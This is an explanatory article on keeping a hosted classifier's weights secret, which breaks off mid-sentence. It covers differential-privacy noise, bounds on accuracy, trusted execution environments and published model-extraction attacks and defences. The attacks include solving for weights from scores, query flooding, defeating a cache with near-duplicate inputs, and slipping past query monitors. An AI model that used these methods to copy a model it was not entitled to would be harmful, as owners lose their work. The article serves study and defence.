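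The draft also distinguishes between publishing results once and answering queries continually. An organisation that publishes once can then delete the original data or move them somewhere more secure, but one that answers queries has to keep them available, which requires a highly secure system. Adding noise to predictions has the same drawback, because each new answer requires the exact weights, so they have to stay on the host's machine for as long as the service runs.

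The phrase "model privacy" can obscure the difference between protecting training data and protecting the weights. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022), a survey of research on hardware protection, avoids the phrase because the private information in a model is basically information about the training data. The survey instead calls a model "confidential" when its owner wants to protect it as intellectual property. *Privacy* (Ozer and Yun, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, presents differential privacy as a possible defence of training data against an attacker who already has the weights, and treats model stealing as a separate problem.

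### Adding the noise somewhere else

The owner could try adding the noise at a different point. Suppose the customer adds it to the input, so that the host receives (1.2, 0.7, 1.1) instead of (1, 1, 1). The score becomes

2.0 × 1.2 − 1.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.3 = 1.6

The host now knows less about the payment, but the machine still needs the exact weights to calculate the 1.6. Kim and Lee show that protecting inputs in this way is logically independent of keeping the model confidential. In a deep network, the software could also add noise to the results passed between layers, but the next layer's weights would still have to be in memory.

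The owner could instead add the noise on its premises. The host computes the exact score of 0.7 and sends it to the owner, who adds 0.4 and forwards 1.1 to the customer. This hides the noise from the host, but the host still has the weights and the exact score.

The owner could also run the entire classifier on its own premises. The host would then have no access to the weights, with or without noise, but the owner would no longer be using the rented machines for predictions. If the owner keeps only some of the layers on its premises, the host has no access to the weights of those layers, and the noise adds nothing to their secrecy.

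### A host that follows the rules

Noise on the predictions does not hide the weights even from an honest-but-curious host, because the host can copy its machine's memory and still follow the agreed procedure. The host also runs the part of the software that draws the noise, so the noise can work as designed while the host obtains the weights.

The host can also try to reconstruct training records from those weights, because private prediction leaves the stored models unprotected.

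A malicious host could also change the software to switch off the noise, or to use a random number generator whose output it can predict. It could sell exact scores to a customer who wants to study the training data. So even for its original purpose, which is to protect training data from customers, prediction noise works only if the host behaves well.

### Sealed memory

The argument against prediction noise does depend on the host being able to read the memory that holds the weights. If special hardware prevents this, the weights can stay secret on a rented machine. *Privado* (2018) describes a prediction service of this kind, which runs inside an enclave, another name for a trusted execution environment. The owner first sends the program and uses attestation to check that the right code is running in the enclave. It then sets up an encrypted channel to the enclave and sends the weights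 through it. The enclave decrypts them and computes the predictions, and the cloud provider's software learns nothing about the weights. (It can still learn the structure of the network, such as the number of layers, which *Privado* does not try to hide.)

This design uses no noise. Adding noise to the predictions would make the weights no safer from the host, which could read them from memory if the enclave failed. NIST notes in its draft that attacks on several existing enclaves have been able to extract sensitive data.

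Noise can still make the model harder for the host to copy if the host signs up as a customer and sends queries to the enclave. It then receives noisy answers and has the same difficulty copying the model from them as any other customer. But the noise is protecting against a customer, and it works the same way whether or not that customer also hosts the enclave.

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute predictions with weights it cannot read, and secure multiparty computation divides the weights among machines so that no single machine has all of them. Here too, the secrecy comes from keeping the readable weights off the host's machine, and an owner can combine either method with differential privacy. Near and Darais describe systems in which cryptography hides the data during the computation and differential privacy limits what the result reveals. They note that such systems are usually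 several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

### Whose data the local model protects

The local model of differential privacy protects only the data to which someone has added noise. It assumes an untrusted collector, and according to NIST, hackers who broke into the collector's server would find only noisy data. An owner who distrusts a cloud provider could therefore easily think this model fits the problem better.

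If the people described in the training data add the noise to their own records, the host still gets a working classifier, including whatever it learned from the noisy records.

If the customers add the noise, it protects their inputs. The host sees (1.2, 0.7, 1.1) instead of the actual payment, but it can still read the weights.

The owner's remaining option is to treat the weights as sensitive data and add noise to them before uploading the model. The host might then receive (2.3, −1.1, 0.2) instead of (2.0, −1.5, 0.5). Unlike noise on the predictions, this would hide the exact weights from the host, but the classifier would also have to predict with the altered weights.

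## Why noise on the weights either fails to hide them or ruins them

The owner at least adds noise on the weights at the right point, before the model leaves its premises. But if the bank uploads (2.3, −1.1, 0.2) instead of (2.0, −1.5, 0.5), the model's answer changes on one of the eight possible payments. A small foreign payment to a new recipient used to score 0.2 and now scores −0.1, so the bank no longer flags it.

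The noise has therefore reduced the bank's fraud detector to seven right answers in eight, and the host has a copy that is just as accurate. More noise would make both worse. The definition of differential privacy lets us calculate how much accuracy the owner must give up for a given level of secrecy.

### Weights as the protected input

To protect a model instead of a dataset, the owner can treat the list of weights, *w*, as the private input. A list is admissible if the host has to consider it possible, and any two admissible lists count as neighbours. The owner applies a random procedure, *M*, to the weights and uploads only the noised copy, *M*(*w*). Differential privacy then requires that, for any set of possible copies, the uploaded copy is at most e^ε times as likely to fall in that set with one admissible list as with another.

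This would protect against the host. In the guessing game at ε = 1, a host that named two candidate models and received a noised copy of one could correctly identify which one at most 73% of the time. Copying the memory or probing the wires would not improve its odds, because of the post-processing property.

That property also covers every prediction the host computes from the noised copy, so the guarantee restricts the predictions as much as it restricts the host's spying. This leads to two limits on accuracy.

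### The limit for one prediction

Suppose one admissible model, *w*, labels a payment "fraud" and another, *w*′, labels it "genuine". The owner wants the noised copy to give the right label with probability at least *p*, whichever model the owner has.

If the owner has *w*′, the copy may wrongly return "fraud" with probability at most 1 − *p*. If the owner has *w*, "fraud" is the right answer, and the copy must return it with probability at least *p*. The definition allows these two probabilities to differ by a factor of at most e^ε, so

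*p* ≤ e^ε (1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, the copy can be right at most 73% of the time, and at ε = 0.1, at most 52%, barely better than a coin toss. An owner who wants 99% needs an ε of at least 4.6.

The same formula limits the host's success in the guessing game, because the host can play by running the disputed payment through its copy and checking the label. On such a payment, the host guesses the model exactly as reliably as the service labels the payment.

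The limit does not apply to inputs on which all admissible models agree. But the host could work out those labels without the owner's model, so customers have little reason to pay for them.

### The limit for many predictions

The trade-off gets much worse because a service has to answer more than one question correctly. Suppose the admissible models can sort *N* inputs into two categories in all 2^*N* possible ways. The logistic regression with 50 weights can do this for 50 inputs if each input has a different single feature switched on, because each label then depends only on the sign of one weight, and the signs can take any combination.

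Suppose also that the noised copy gets all *N* labels right at least half the time, whichever model the owner has. Now consider the copy of one particular model, *w*₀. Every possible labelling is the right one for some admissible model, and the copy of that model produces it with probability at least 1/2. By the definition, the copy of *w*₀ must then produce it with probability at least ½e^(−ε). The copy of *w*₀ can produce only one labelling at a time, so these probabilities add up to at most 1:

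2^*N* · ½e^(−ε) ≤ 1, which gives ε ≥ (*N* − 1) ln 2

For 50 inputs, ε must be at least 34. At that value, the definition lets probabilities differ by a factor of more than 500 trillion, so it gives no protection in practice.

This is a packing argument, so called because it packs many distinct right answers into a total probability of 1. Hardt and Talwar (2009), in *On the Geometry of Differential Privacy*, used one to calculate how much noise a private database must add when it answers many linear queries. De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, extended it to queries of any kind. In De's version, 2^*s* databases lie within a distance Δ of each other, and their true answers are far apart. Accurate private answers then require an ε above (*s* − 1)/Δ. The limit for models is the same result with weights in place of databases and a distance of 1 between any two models. (De defines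 ε with powers of 2 instead of e, which accounts for the factor ln 2.)

Tolerating a few mistakes still leaves a high minimum ε. If the copy only has to get 45 of the 50 labels right, again at least half the time, each set of 50 answers it gives can count as correct for about 2.4 million different labellings. This lowers the minimum ε by ln(2.4 million), or 14.7, to about 19.

Both limits apply to every procedure *M*, whatever the shape of its noise. They also apply if the host cleans up the copy, for example by rounding it or moving it back into the admissible range.

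### Fifty weights, hidden this time

The logistic regression trained on 10,000 records needed noise with an average length of 1 to protect a training record at ε = 1. That noise was calibrated to 0.02, the largest shift in the weights that one record could cause. To hide the weights themselves, the company has to calibrate the noise to the largest distance between two admissible models.

The training objective, *J*, limits how long the list of weights can be. If all the weights are zero, every record contributes ln 2 to the average error, so *J*(0) = ln 2. Training finds the minimum of *J*, which cannot be higher than that. The regularisation term alone therefore cannot exceed ln 2 either:

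(Λ/2)‖*f*‖² ≤ ln 2, so ‖*f*‖ ≤ √(2 ln 2 / 0.01) ≈ 11.8

If the company counts every list within this limit as admissible, two models that point in opposite directions can be 23.5 apart. The same recipe then gives noise with an average length of 50 × 23.5, or about 1,180.

| At ε = 1 | Noise that hides one training record | Noise that hides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance between neighbours | 0.02 | 23.5 |
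| Average length of the noise | 1 | 1,180 |
| Average length with ten times as many records | 0.1 | 1,180 |
| Agreement with the original label on the clearest input | Nearly 100% | About 53% |

The clearest possible input has a length of 1 and points in the same direction as the weights. Its score is at most 11.8, and the noise typically moves that score up or down by about 170, so the noisy model's label matches the original about 53% of the time. For an input with a score of 1, which the original model gives a 73% probability, the labels match 50.2% of the time.

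More training data does not reduce the noise needed to protect the weights, because the range of possible models stays the same. A tighter estimate of that range does not help either, because halving the maximum length of the weight vector would halve both the noise and the largest possible score. With this recipe at ε = 1, the average length of the noise is the maximum length of the weight vector multiplied by twice the number of weights. That multiple is 100 for a model with 50 weights and would be 540,000 for ResNet-20, which has 270,000 weights.

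The company could reduce the noise to length 1 again by raising ε to about 1,180, but the definition would then allow probabilities to differ by a factor with more than 500 digits. A better recipe might work with a smaller ε, but by the packing argument, no recipe with an ε below 34 could label all 50 single-feature inputs correctly half the time.

### A copy good enough to sell is good enough to steal

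The owner would face this dilemma even without these formulas, because the host serves customers from the same file it could steal. If the noised copy is accurate enough for customers to pay for, the host has a product it could sell. It can run the copy without query limits, retrain it, and keep it after the contract ends. If the copy is too inaccurate to be worth stealing, customers get inaccurate answers. At the extreme, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Weight Transmission* (2018) notes that sending completely random weights would give "perfect weight privacy, but no utility at all".

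Gupta and Singh (2022) published a version of the proposal in *A Differential Approach for Data and Classification Service based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. In their system, the owner of a classifier adds Laplace noise to it before uploading it to an honest-but-curious cloud provider. The classifier is a naive Bayes model, which stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature in each category and picks the category that best fits a new input. Gupta and Singh conclude that attackers cannot get the sensitive model from the cloud, and they support this with a proof that the noise satisfies ε-differential privacy.

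But they calibrate the noise to the training records. For a mean, they set the sensitivity to the feature's range divided by *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of records. Their test on Iris, a small collection of flower measurements, used 135 training records. If a measurement ranges over 6 centimetres, the sensitivity is 0.044 centimetres, and at ε = 2 the average noise on the mean is 0.022 centimetres. Hiding the mean itself would require a sensitivity of 6 centimetres and average noise of 3 centimetres.

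Gupta and Singh's accuracy figures fit this dilemma. At ε = 2, the noised system classified 14 of the 15 test flowers correctly, as many as without noise, so the cloud had a copy as accurate as the original. With more noise, at ε = 0.01, it classified only 8 correctly. On Nursery, a larger dataset about school applications, accuracy fell from 76% without noise to 34% at ε = 0.01. The researchers also added noise to the data they classified, so the noise on the model accounts for only part of these losses.

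### Hiding only the exact numbers

An owner who wants to hide only the exact weights can do so with light noise, but the host still gets a working copy of the model, which is enough for most thieves. With noise of length 1, the host would not know any of the logistic regression's 50 weights precisely, but the classifier would still work.

This kind of secrecy has some value in one case. An owner could put a deliberately coarse model on the host's machines and keep a better one on its own machines for its best customers, so that the host could steal only the coarse one. The owner would not need differential privacy for this, because rounding the weights or training a smaller model would work just as well.

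The owner would also have to avoid uploading freshly noised copies of the same weights too often. If it uploaded one every week, the host could average the 52 copies after a year and reduce the noise to about a seventh of that in a single copy.

A similar idea is to assume that the host already knows roughly what the model is. If a company has retrained a public model, the admissible weights all lie close to the public ones, so much less noise is needed. But the company's changes are also small. With the recipe for the logistic regression, the noise would still be 100 times as long as the largest change the company could have made, so the host and the customers would do better with the free public model.

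### Weaker definitions

Adding a small δ to the definition of differential privacy is of little use for hidden weights, although it can reduce the noise considerably in other settings. Hardt and Talwar found that for some sets of *d* queries, strict differential privacy needs √*d* times as much noise as the version with a δ. For hidden weights, with δ = 0.00001, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives noise with an average length of about 800 instead of 1,180, and agreement on the clearest input rises from 53% to 54%. The minimum ε of 34 hardly changes, because δ only reduces the 1/2 in the packing argument to 0.49999.

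Distance-based privacy, also called metric privacy, changes the definition more by replacing e^ε with e^(ε‖*w* − *w*′‖), so the protection weakens as two models get further apart. Only nearly identical models must then be hard to tell apart.

This definition allows useful models, mostly because it no longer requires the secrecy the owner wanted. The noise of length 1 that protected a training record already satisfies it, with an ε of 50 per unit of distance. With that noise, a host can distinguish two models 0.02 apart at most 73% of the time. If they are 1 apart, which is still less than a tenth of the maximum length of the weights, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. The host therefore knows the model to within a small distance, as it did when the owner hid only the exact numbers.

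Packing arguments also work for metric privacy, and *Geometry-Adaptive Mechanisms for Private Synthetic Data* (2026) uses one to find the minimum error of synthetic datasets. For the 50-weight classifier, ε must by this argument be at least 1.4 per unit of distance, so that the factor for the two most distant models still reaches e^34.

### Noise that a key can remove

The limits on accuracy assume that the predictions come only from the host's copy. The owner can avoid these limits by keeping a record of the noise and subtracting its effect from the host's results. In the bank's case, the noise was (0.3, 0.4, −0.3). The host computes a score of 1.1 for the payment (1, 1, 1) and sends it to the bank. The bank subtracts the noise's contribution, 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.4, and gets the exact score of 0.7.

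Because the noise no longer harms the predictions, the owner can make it as large as they like. If the owner uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, the noise can make every possible upload equally likely. The upload then contains no information about the weights.

This is encryption, with the noise as the key. It is also a simple form of secret sharing, since the host and the owner each hold one part of a sum and neither part is informative alone. The secrecy comes from keeping the key from the host, not from the calibration rules of differential privacy. The owner cannot give the key to customers, because the host could sign up as one, so someone the owner trusts has to remove the noise from every answer.

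### DP-Weights

Several published methods add noise to weights for privacy, so they are easy to mistake for ways of hiding a model. *Too Good to be True?* (Zagardo, 2024) presents one called DP-Weights, which adds noise to a finished model so that developers who chose the wrong noise level do not have to repeat a long DP-SGD training run.

Zagardo calibrates the noise to the largest change that one training record is supposed to cause in the weights:

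Δ*W* = *E*η*C* / (*NB*)

With *E* = 10 passes through the data, a training step size of η = 0.00005, a clipping limit of *C* = 1, *N* = 1,000 records and *B* = 10 records per step, Δ*W* is 0.00000005. At ε = 1, the standard Gaussian formula then gives noise of about 0.0000003 per weight. Zagardo adds a further term of about 0.01, fitted to make the results resemble those of DP-SGD, and nearly all the noise comes from this term.

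The bound is also weaker than it looks for a deep network, because it includes the direct effect of a record's own gradients but not how those gradients change every later training step.

To test DP-Weights, Zagardo fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 1,000 records and tried to tell them apart from 1,000 others by the model's confidence. In the comparison across batch sizes, this attack was about as accurate against DP-Weights as against DP-SGD, though DP-SGD did better on a measure that combines all confidence thresholds. The attack tests only whether a record was in the training data. An adversary who just wants to use the model can run the noised version, which Zagardo intends to work well.

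### Noised uploads in federated learning

Federated learning looks even more like the owner's proposal. Several clients, such as hospitals, each train a model on their own data and send the updated weights to a central server. The server averages them into a global model and sends it back for another round. The clients often distrust the server, so they add noise to their weights before uploading them, as in the local model of differential privacy.

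In federated learning, the noise is meant to protect the clients' training data. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) describes adding noise directly to each hospital's weights for this reason, and warns that strong noise can harm high-dimensional models, such as those for 3D brain scans. In *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026) consider an honest-but-curious manufacturer that runs the server and trains a fault detector with data from its customers' sites. The noise limits what the manufacturer can learn about single records at each site, but the manufacturer still assembles the finished fault detector, which it needs to service the machines.

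*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong et al., 2025) divides locally private federated learning schemes into those that add noise to the gradients during local training and those that randomise the weights directly. Its example of direct randomisation is *LDP-FL* (Sun, Qian and Chen, 2020), which treats any two possible values of a weight as neighbours. For a single weight, this gives the guarantee a model owner would want.

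The method replaces each weight with one of two values outside its true range. If a weight can be anything from −1 to 1, then at ε = 1 the client reports either 2.16 or −2.16. A true weight of 0.5 becomes 2.16 with a probability of 62% and −2.16 otherwise. A single report is nearly useless, but the errors tend to cancel when many reports are averaged. If 10,000 clients all have a weight of 0.5, the average of their reports is typically within about 0.02 of 0.5. Sun and colleagues found that this method reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point at ε = 1 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

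The ε in this scheme covers one weight, and the total for a whole model would be far larger. Each client sends its weights separately, anonymously and at random times to keep the server from combining them. This would not work for a hosted classifier, because the host must know which weights belong together to run it.

Averaging does not help a model owner either, because the server in *LDP-FL* computes the accurate average itself and so has the working model. If an owner uploaded 10,000 noised copies of its classifier so that their average gave good predictions, the host could keep that average.

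## What prediction noise does against customers who copy a model

Prediction noise is more likely to protect a model from a customer, who sees only the answers the service sends out. But a customer can still attempt model extraction by choosing inputs and working backwards from the answers.

### Solving for the weights

If the bank's fraud detector returns exact scores, a customer can copy it with four queries:

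| Input | Score | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −0.3 | The bias is −0.3 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.7 | The first weight is 1.7 + 0.3 = 2.0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1.8 | The second weight is −1.8 + 0.3 = −1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.2 | The third weight is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |

As with the one-layer classifier described earlier, *d* + 1 well-chosen scores are enough to copy a model with *d* features. Tramèr and colleagues published this attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). It also works if the service returns probabilities, because each probability *p* from a logistic regression corresponds to exactly one score, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

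Networks with more layers take more work to copy. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares the task to breaking a cipher by feeding it chosen messages, except that neural networks, unlike ciphers, aren't designed to resist this. The MIT lecture notes mentioned earlier, *Lecture 19* (Vaikuntanathan, Ozer and Yun, 2026), explain an attack on a common type of two-layer network. If the customer moves the input along a straight line, the output also follows a straight line, except that it bends wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. The change in slope at a bend reveals that unit's weights except for their sign, which takes one more query to find. The customer finds each bend by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and the total number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units.

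This procedure does not extend to deeper networks. In theory, a designer could build a deep network whose answers look random, so that no efficient attack could copy it, but training a network to recognise fraud does not produce such a network. The risk is clearer for many classifiers that banks might use on tables of payments. *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, gives algorithms that use queries to reconstruct decision trees, random forests and similar models with provably perfect fidelity.

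A thief who can't solve for the weights can train a substitute on the model's answers instead. People usually call this distillation when the target is a commercial language model. Anand and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small budget was enough to match OpenAI's GPT-3.5 approximately in performance. Each answer from a language model is a whole text, which gives a substitute far more to learn from than the single label a classifier returns.

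### Copying from labels alone

The owner could return only labels, without scores. This makes copying harder, but a customer who chooses inputs well can still copy the model with surprisingly few of them.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use the example of a classifier that divides a circle with a straight line through its centre. A thief can find the line's angle to within 0.001 radians in twelve queries by repeatedly asking for the label of the point halfway along the remaining range and discarding the half that cannot contain the line. Learning the angle that precisely from randomly chosen labelled points takes on the order of a thousand points, because only the rare ones close to the line help to locate it.

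The most revealing inputs are therefore those near the decision boundary, where the label changes.

### Flipping labels near the boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, built a defence on this observation. Their boundary differentially private layer is a piece of software that sits between a two-category classifier and its customers. The owner chooses a width, Δ, for the zone around the boundary, and the layer handles each query as follows:

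1. If it has already stored a noisy answer for exactly this input, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise, it runs the classifier to get the true label.
3. It raises and then lowers each feature by Δ, one feature at a time, and runs the classifier on every altered input.
4. If all the labels agree, it returns the true label.
5. If any label differs, the input is near the boundary. The layer flips the true label with a fixed probability, stores the result and returns it.

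The third step can be expensive. An input with 113 features may need 226 extra predictions.

The guarantee borrows its form from differential privacy, but the neighbouring inputs are neither datasets nor models. They are any two queries in the boundary zone. A customer who sees both noisy labels should be unable to tell whether the two true labels match, and the odds that they match must stay between e^(−ε) and e^ε. If the layer keeps each label with probability *p*, the odds after two identical answers are

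(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

Setting this equal to e^ε gives

*p* = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

At ε = 0.01, the layer keeps a label with probability 0.535 and flips it with probability 0.465. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) has the same formula but gives the flip probability as 0.48. The layer's ε is not comparable with the standard one. By the standard definition, with the two possible labels as neighbours, a layer that flips 46.5% of labels has an ε of ln(0.535/0.465), or 0.14.

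Zheng and colleagues' definition covers only two answers at a time, so it does not establish their conclusion that an adversary cannot locate the boundary within the zone, however many queries it sends. The definition also assumes even odds that two labels match, whereas an adversary knows that two inputs very close together probably share a label. The adversary can pool the noisy answers from a hundred such inputs, which together reveal much more than any pair.

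### Mushrooms and census records

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on two public datasets. Mushrooms has 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms, each labelled poisonous or edible. Adult has 48,842 census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, with every feature scaled to between −1 and 1. They set Δ to 0.125 and ε to 0.01.

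The simulated attacker knew the type of model but saw only its output labels. It took pairs of inputs with different labels, searched the line between them for the decision boundary, and trained a copy on the results. After about the first 5,000 queries, the noise layer reduced the copy's agreement with the original on inputs near the boundary by up to 12 percentage points. In three of the four tests, more than 80% of the answers were still the true labels after 20,000 queries, but the share was lower for the logistic regression on Adult.

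The width of the zone mattered more than ε. Widening it from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered the agreement by up to 12 points. Reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4 points, even though the smaller ε raises the flip probability from 22% to 46.5%.

This protection also reduces accuracy for honest customers. Xian and colleagues give an argument suggesting that they lose about as much as the thief does. Suppose 40% of inputs fall in the zone and the layer answers them by tossing a fair coin. Customers then get wrong labels for 20% of inputs. The thief cannot tell the real model from one that gives the opposite label everywhere in the zone, and has to guess between them. One guess gives a perfect copy and the other gives a copy that agrees with the real model on 60% of inputs, so on average the copy is also right for 80% of inputs.

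The results for the boundary layer fit this pattern. With 1,000 queries, customers received correct labels about 90% of the time, and the thief's copy agreed with the original about 62% of the time. As the number of queries rose to 20,000, both figures moved towards 80%. However, the argument assumes that the layer flips labels with a probability of exactly 50%. A layer that flips 46.5% of labels still returns the correct label slightly more often than the wrong one, which a thief can exploit with enough queries.

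Flipping labels at the same rate everywhere would be worse for the owner. Xian and colleagues show that a thief can then recover the exact model if the service is right more than half the time. In another experiment, on telling handwritten 2s from 8s, they let the thief optimise its queries against several possible defences. The thief's copy was nearly always more faithful to the original model than the noisy answers customers received.

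In a longer version of their study, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation* (2022), Zheng and colleagues extended the layer to more than two categories and tested it on image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the thief sent randomly chosen, unrelated photographs from a public collection, the layer lowered the copy's agreement with the original by only 1.5 percentage points. When the thief looked for photographs near the boundary, the reductions were 4 points on MNIST and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. Zheng and colleagues suspect that their test for closeness to the boundary works poorly on inputs with thousands of features. They also acknowledge that the layer cannot stop attacks that use probabilities, because it only changes labels.

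### Averaging the answers

If the layer drew fresh noise every time, a thief could send the same input repeatedly and take the majority label. With a flip probability *q*, the number of repeats needed to be right 95% of the time is about

(1.645 · √(*q*(1 − *q*)) / (1/2 − *q*))²

This gives about 540 repeats at *q* = 0.465 and 1,700 at *q* = 0.48. At ε = 1, the layer flips 16% of labels, so the majority of five answers is right 97% of the time.

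The same attack works on noisy scores. Suppose the bank adds fresh Laplace noise with a scale of 0.5 to every score, and a customer sends each of the four inputs in the table 1,000 times. By averaging the scores for each input, the customer can recover the weights with a typical error of about 0.03. A copy with errors of that size gives all eight possible payments the same labels as the bank's model.

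The boundary layer caches its answers so that a customer who sends the same query 540 times gets the same noisy label 540 times. But the cache matches only exact repeats. If the service accepts fractional values, the customer can enter 0.999 instead of 1 and receive a fresh draw of noise. The owner could prevent this by rounding inputs before looking them up, where rounding does not change what the customer is asking.

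Some attacks never need to repeat an input. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe one on a noisy parity function, which reports whether an odd number of features from a secret set are switched on. Suppose the service flips 10% of its answers. To test whether a feature is in the set, the thief sends a random input, then the same input with that feature switched. The true answers differ only if the feature is in the set. The comparison gives the right result 82% of the time, because it works when both answers are correct and also when both are flipped. A few dozen comparisons with different random inputs are enough to tell whether the feature is in the set. Every input is new, so a cache of past answers doesn't prevent the attack.

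### Query flooding

Two related papers develop averaging into a systematic attack called query-flooding parameter duplication. The thief chooses *n* + 1 inputs for a model with *n* features, sends each one *r* times, averages the answers, and solves the resulting equations for the weights. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) tests the attack on logistic regressions protected by the boundary layer. On the Mushrooms dataset, the copy agreed with the original on 61% of inputs after 1,000 queries and 88% after 20,000. It also reached 88% on two other datasets.

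In *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) made the attack work with fewer queries. Their attacker starts by sending each query twice, then keeps doubling the number of repeats until the averaged answers are precise enough. On four datasets, the stolen copies agreed with models protected by the boundary layer more than 80% of the time, almost as often as copies of unprotected models agreed with their originals.

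Neither result settles whether the layer, used as its designers intended, would fail. Yan and colleagues set ε to 1, so the layer flipped 16% of labels near the boundary instead of 46.5%. Flooding with identical queries also achieves nothing against a working cache. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, states without qualification that the attack broke the boundary layer. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports only that the layer fails without caching. This distinction should give an owner little reassurance, however, because Yan and colleagues point out that extraction came close to 90% in the original experiments of Zheng and colleagues, which involved no flooding.

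### Noise that grows as the model leaks

Yan and colleagues responded to their own attack with a defence that adds more noise as a customer learns more. A monitor compares each query and its answer with the training data, subtracts whatever earlier queries had already revealed, and keeps a running estimate of the total leakage, *L*. The owner sets a limit, *L*ₜ. The ε for the next answer is

ε = √(*k*(*L*ₜ − *L*))

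where *k* is a constant that depends on the total privacy budget. In an example that Yan and colleagues plot, the limit is 10 and ε starts at 1. If the boundary layer used these values, it would flip 16% of labels near the boundary at first, 21% once half the limit was gone, and 30% at nine-tenths of the limit. At the limit itself, every answer near the boundary would be a coin toss.

Under a sustained flood of queries, this kept the accuracy of the stolen copies between 50% and 60%, not much better than guessing on tasks with two labels. The monitor also warned of copying sooner than an earlier system did. When a spam filter's owner set 60% as the tolerable level of copying, the monitor gave a warning after 799 queries, by which time the copy agreed with the original on 70% of emails. The earlier system took 1,692 queries, by which time agreement had reached 90%.

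The defense may again make the service worse for honest customers. After 20,000 queries, the accuracy of the protected service ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the settings. The owner also has to decide whose queries to count together. If each account is counted separately, a thief can divide the queries among fifty accounts. A single count for all customers lets ordinary use gradually exhaust the limit, and a vandal could make the service useless by flooding it with queries. Zheng and colleagues had rejected monitoring for a similar reason, since counting all customers together produces many false alarms. Yan and colleagues say their method mainly slows extraction and does not eliminate it.

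### Limits on spotting a thief

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), by Ari Karchmer, shows a limit on how well a better monitor could recognise thieves by the pattern of their queries and block them. Karchmer considers defences that analyse the distribution of a customer's queries, and asks that they let honest customers use the model freely and catch anyone who tries to reverse-engineer it.

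For models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence of this kind has both properties. The proof assumes a strong version of Learning Parity with Noise, the standard cryptographic assumption that no fast algorithm can recover a secret parity function from random noisy examples. The thief in the earlier parity example succeeded by choosing its inputs. The attack builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which studies how to learn through an untrusted intermediary. The thief disguises its queries so that the defence cannot tell them from honest ones without breaking the assumption.

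The theorem rules out a general proof of security for such monitors, but a particular monitor may still catch real thieves, most of whom will not use cryptography to disguise their queries. It also does not rule out defences other than monitoring, such as changing the answers or capping every customer's queries.

### Making theft expensive

An owner may not need provable security. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) note in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that a primary reason to extract a model is to get one for less than the cost of training it from scratch. If noise and query limits make copying more expensive than training, a rational thief will train a model instead.

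Suppose a service charges one cent per answer, and a thief wants reliable labels for 1,000 inputs near the boundary. Without noise, the labels cost $10. If the thief has to send 540 variants of each input because of the noise, the labels cost $5,400, and collecting them takes about a year and a half at a limit of 1,000 queries a day. A fraud detector may be out of date by then. The added cost and delay could deter someone who could build a similar model for a few thousand dollars, but not a competitor who lacks the bank's years of payment records. Noise also doesn't protect a very small model. At the same price and daily limit, the 4,000 queries that defeated the bank's Laplace noise cost $40 and take four days.

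Zheng and colleagues make a version of this argument in their longer study. In one test, a thief needed 15,000 additional queries to raise its copy's agreement from 90% to 97%. The layer cancelled this gain but made 11% of answers wrong. They consider this a good trade because the thief wastes 15,000 queries while only about 1,500 answers are wrong. But a wrong answer can cost a customer much more than a query does. The layer's mistakes also fall mostly on borderline payments, where a bank most needs help.

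Other methods make copying a model harder without changing its predictions. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making customers complete a computation before they receive a prediction, with harder computations for queries that reveal more. A cap on queries also leaves predictions unchanged, but it inconveniences large customers, and a thief can get around it by using several accounts.

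### The host as a customer

The host can also open an account, buy predictions and train a copy of the model on them, even if the owner has sealed or encrypted the weights. Query limits and prediction noise therefore remain useful when the weights are secret.

The host has some advantages over an ordinary thief. It recovers part of the money it spends on queries, because the owner pays it rent for the machines. It also controls the disks and can restart the service at any time. If the software saves its query counts and cached answers on the host's disk, the host can use up its allowance, restore an earlier copy of the file, and repeat the same queries to get answers with fresh noise. Encrypting the file does not prevent this, since the earlier encrypted copy is still valid. The owner has to keep the counts and the cache on its own premises, or give the protected software a way to detect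 an outdated file.

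## Trusted execution environments: hiding the weights in hardware

The host can still read the weights in its memory after noise is added. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by having the processor encrypt a region of memory with a key that the machine's operator cannot get. *Privado* used an early kind of TEE that protects a single program. The current kind protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud provider rents out, and can extend that protection to a GPU.

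### From encrypted file to running classifier

If a bank wants to run a fraud detector this way, the process has six steps:

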